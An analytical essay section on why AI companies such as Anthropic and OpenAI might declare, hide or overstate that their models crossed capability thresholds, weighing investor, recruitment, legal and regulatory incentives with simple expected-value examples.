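Anthropic's declaration in November is hard to explain if declaring a crossing only costs money. But a declaration can also bring a company investors, recruits, influence over new laws, or practice with safeguards it expects to need soon. In the decision rule, these gains make up B, the benefit of declaring. If B is larger than C, the cost of crossing, the company does better by declaring, even if nobody would find out about an undeclared crossing. It may then declare too early, or declare a crossing that hasn't happened.

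### Treating a model as if it had crossed

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not determined that the model needed them. The company explained in *Activating ASL3 protections* that acting early let it develop, test and refine the safeguards before it depended on them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started preparing before it had a model that required the safeguards because it expected its next models to be increasingly likely to cross the threshold.

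Anthropic still sold Opus 4 with the safeguards in place. Automatic filters checked conversations and blocked a narrow class of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which moderately raised computing costs. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding the model's weights. It could remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

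Installing safeguards before a formal finding works like insurance. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has crossed a capability threshold, and that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cost it 100 in lawsuits and lost trust. Its expected loss is 30, so safeguards that cost 10 and prevent the loss are worth installing. Once they are in place, formally finding that the model has crossed the threshold costs the company little more, so it loses much of its motive to understate the model's capabilities.

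Anthropic's decision was less voluntary than its use of "proactively" suggests, though. Its policy required the stricter safeguards for any model that it had not determined to be sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic had not determined this for Opus 4, so on a plain reading the policy already required them. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* wondered how a model that had "reached ASL-3" differed from one that Anthropic treated as if it had. The safeguards are the same, but if their activation is provisional, Anthropic can withdraw them later without reversing a formal finding.

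OpenAI has taken similar precautions. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity, and GPT-6 Astra as High for biology, without definitive evidence that either had reached that level. In both cases, it could add safeguards and still release the model.

### When the precaution is a delay

Precaution is harder to justify commercially when it means waiting. In the example above, a company would lose 60 by delaying to avoid an expected loss of 30. If the precaution proves unnecessary, the company can switch off a filter but can't recover the time lost to a delay. It may also bear less of the harm from faster AI research, because that harm might reach the public through many companies' models, whereas investigators can trace a chatbot's help with building a weapon to its developer.

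OpenAI didn't extend its caution to AI research even for GPT-6 Astra, when a High rating for self-improvement would have added little burden. The burden of a High rating therefore can't fully explain why OpenAI treated AI research differently.

Anthropic, on the other hand, lost some time by postponing the pretraining of its next model, but the delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The loss of time was also probably small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since other research continues, though he thought this estimate was slightly too low.

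### Investors, customers and recruits

Rapid self-improvement worries safety researchers but can appeal to investors, because a company whose models speed up its research may get ahead of its competitors. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the technology analyst Michael Spencer, who observed that the latest very large seed investments had gone to start-ups working on recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's share-offering document as making recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan. On that reading, Anthropic was telling investors that it would lose to its rivals without self-improvement.

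Anthropic's June 2026 account of AI speeding up its own work included results that would impress investors or customers. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic also reported that, in a test, Mythos Preview made code that trains a small model run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

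A month earlier, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Wharton professor Ethan Mollick saw "some marketing" in the June account, but also "a lot of very sincere beliefs". Anthropic was probably sincere, because it also qualified its claims. It expected the true gain in output to be somewhat lower than the poll suggested, and warned readers not to treat the 52-fold figure as a real-world speed-up in training.

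A reputation for candour may also attract staff. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic had recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and finds that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked this but suspected that some candidates name a practice mainly to show that they would fit in. If so, companies might overestimate how many recruits an honest declaration would attract.

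It's hard to tell much from share prices about what investors want. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on 30 November, when it announced its delay and its 14-day waiting period. They had dipped below the offering price the week before. The Straits Times gave no cause for the rise, and many other things affect a single morning's price.

These commercial gains weaken the incentive argument less than they seem to, because a company can get most of the publicity without a formal finding. Anthropic published its June account without declaring that it had crossed any threshold. B therefore includes only what a declaration adds to claims the company can already make. A declaration might add credibility, since investors have more reason to believe a finding that obliges the company to spend money than a boast that doesn't. But Anthropic made its November declaration quietly, in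 an amended filing, and a company that declared mainly for publicity would probably have announced it more prominently.

### Liability for hiding and for exaggerating

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) explains that companies offering shares to the public must disclose the risks to investors. These risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

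Anthropic registered its shares under the Securities Act of 1933 (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026, cover). Section 11 of that Act lets buyers sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Buyers generally don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them, though the company can reduce the damages by showing that something else caused their losses.

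Securities law exposes a company to lawsuits whichever way it misleads investors. Suppose it hides that it has crossed a capability threshold and sells shares at $80, and the price falls to $60 when investors learn that it has to slow its research. Buyers have lost $20 a share. Now suppose it falsely claims that AI has doubled the pace of its research, and sells shares worth $80 for $100. When the promised models arrive late and the price falls to $80, buyers have also lost $20 a share. The law therefore gives the company a reason to be accurate, and so to declare a crossing only if one has happened.

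General warnings are easy to give and offer some protection. A company can tell investors that its research might accelerate without deciding whether it already has. But American courts have held that describing a risk as merely possible can mislead investors if the risk has already materialised. A company would therefore be taking a legal risk if it wrote that it "may" cross a capability threshold after its staff had concluded that it already had. "May" would be safer if the staff had not finished assessing the evidence. The law thus encourages companies to disclose what they know, but it might also discourage them from finding out whether they have crossed a threshold.

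The law also gives judgements some protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis, so a company is safer if it explains how it reached its determination and how uncertain that determination is.

However, securities law protects shareholders, who may not care about the same things as the public. Faster AI research is central to Anthropic's value, but a large company that earns most of its money elsewhere could more easily argue that the same acceleration was not material.

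### Influence over new laws

A declaration can also help a company argue for regulation. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing for several risks, including automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's accompanying framework included penalties for false statements and a system for assigning evaluators, so that companies could not pick the most lenient one.

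Anthropic declared its research threshold met on 10 November, and on 30 November Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements:

- risk assessments whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally
- testing and audits by government agencies or licensed outsiders
- evaluators inside each company with roughly the same access as employees
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a model with "significantly greater capabilities" may help improve future models
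- broader measures to pace the development of frontier AI.

Amodei also wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous releases, training and internal use. He argued that the only way to make every company comply was "to mandate it in law", as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. A declaration makes such a law look more urgent, and the law would slow Anthropic's American rivals as well as Anthropic itself.

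David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argued that large AI companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance while the makers of small custom models cannot. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue from a company earning $20 billion and 20% from one earning $100 million. On this view, a leading company might exaggerate the danger to obtain a law that hurts its smaller rivals. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks had already suggested in September that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which set off new calls for reform, was "orchestrated".

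Whether Sacks is right about costs depends on which companies the law would cover. Amodei's proposals concern frontier models, and lawmakers could exempt small companies, as California exempts them from its heaviest duties. The waiting period would most burden the companies that improve their models fastest, so it isn't a fixed cost. It could still help a leading company if rivals also had to wait whenever they caught up.

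Amodei also opposes some measures that a self-serving company would be expected to request. Mowshowitz quotes him arguing that a federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. OpenAI's earlier proposal fits the charge of capture better. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had specified in far more detail how federal law would override state law than how anyone would define thresholds or measure capabilities.

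A milder criticism doesn't assume that Amodei is insincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. Karpf also questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, an objection that applies to letting Anthropic decide whether it has crossed a capability threshold, whichever answer it gives.

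The political benefit of declaring may be small. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders, who were becoming a political liability. In early December, VandeHei and Allen found that Amodei's first call for a slowdown had produced no new laws after eleven weeks. A company that expected its warnings to annoy the government might count this part of B as a loss.

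### How a waiting period would change the incentive

If Amodei's waiting period became law, crossing a threshold would delay developers more. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. This assumes that the rule started in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement. The 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted voluntarily would postpone them by about two and four weeks respectively if it lasted throughout the period of rapid progress. Häggström (2026) called Anthropic's offer inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

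Both versions depend on a capability threshold. Anthropic's own wait applies to a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", and the proposed law would apply to one with "significantly greater" capabilities. If developers judged this themselves, they could describe large improvements as modest or divide them into small ones. Suppose a gain of 10 points on some index counted as significant. A company could improve its model by 30 points in four upgrades of 7.5 points each and never have to wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each upgrade with the last model that had completed a waiting period.

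In the earlier invented example, C was 100, B was 20 and the loss from discovery, L, was 300, so staying silent was the better choice if the chance of discovery was below 27%. If a mandatory wait raised C to 300, that threshold would rise to 93%. Amodei's other proposals would encourage declaring, because evaluators inside the company would make discovery more likely. But even if they raised the chance of discovery to 50%, L would have to exceed 560 for declaring to be the better choice. Without strong outside checks and penalties, a waiting period that relied on self-assessment would therefore probably make determinations less honest.

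Lifland is more optimistic than Amodei about limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research. Such a limit would need its own enforcement, but it would leave companies less to interpret than a threshold for "significantly greater" capabilities.

### Bold in public, cautious in the finding

A company can tell investors that AI has transformed its research and still formally conclude that it has not crossed its threshold, and both statements may be true. If Anthropic's staff did produce four times as much, algorithmic progress would double under the square-root assumption used earlier. With training compute still tripling each year, the acceleration factor would be only 1.5. The poll result in the June account was therefore consistent with the company's finding in August that it had not doubled its pace.

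Under Anthropic's policy, a formal determination that progress has doubled triggers security work, logging and sometimes outside review, while a striking claim about staff productivity triggers nothing. The company therefore has a reason to use the most impressive measure when it advertises and the most demanding one when it assesses itself. This can happen without anyone lying, especially if one team writes for the public and another assesses the risk. A determination also requires stronger evidence than a news story, for which "early signs" of self-improvement are enough.

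Securities law and the state bans on misleading statements limit how far a company can distort either claim, but they don't require it to use the same measure for both. A company could make the two claims easier to compare by publishing its estimated acceleration factor alongside any claim about productivity. If it gave investors and its risk assessors different factors for the same period, that would be much better evidence of understatement than a bold advertisement followed by a cautious finding.

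### When the benefit outweighs the cost

Suppose a declaration is worth 30 to a company in extra interest from investors and customers, 15 in recruitment, 25 in political influence and 10 in early practice with safeguards, so B is 80. The threat of investor lawsuits belongs mainly in L, which is again 300. Whether the company should declare a real crossing then depends on what the crossing requires.

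| What crossing requires | C | Net result of declaring | When silence pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security that is mostly in place already | 30 | Gain of 50 | Never |
| New safeguards but no delay | 100 | Loss of 20 | Chance of discovery below 7% |
| A long delay | 300 | Loss of 220 | Chance of discovery below 73% |

In the first case, the company would also gain 50 by declaring a crossing that had not happened, unless somebody exposed the exaggeration. If r is the chance of exposure and M is the resulting loss, overstatement pays when

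B − C > rM.

If M is also 300, overstatement pays as long as the chance of exposure is below about 17%.

OpenAI's High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra in November resembles the first case. The rating required little that the company wasn't already doing, and it advertised progress towards OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher. There is no sign that OpenAI exaggerated, but its willingness to declare High is weak evidence of whether it would declare Critical, where its framework requires a halt. Anthropic's declaration did not automatically require a delay, so it is also weak evidence of what the company would do if it had a clear lead and had to stop.
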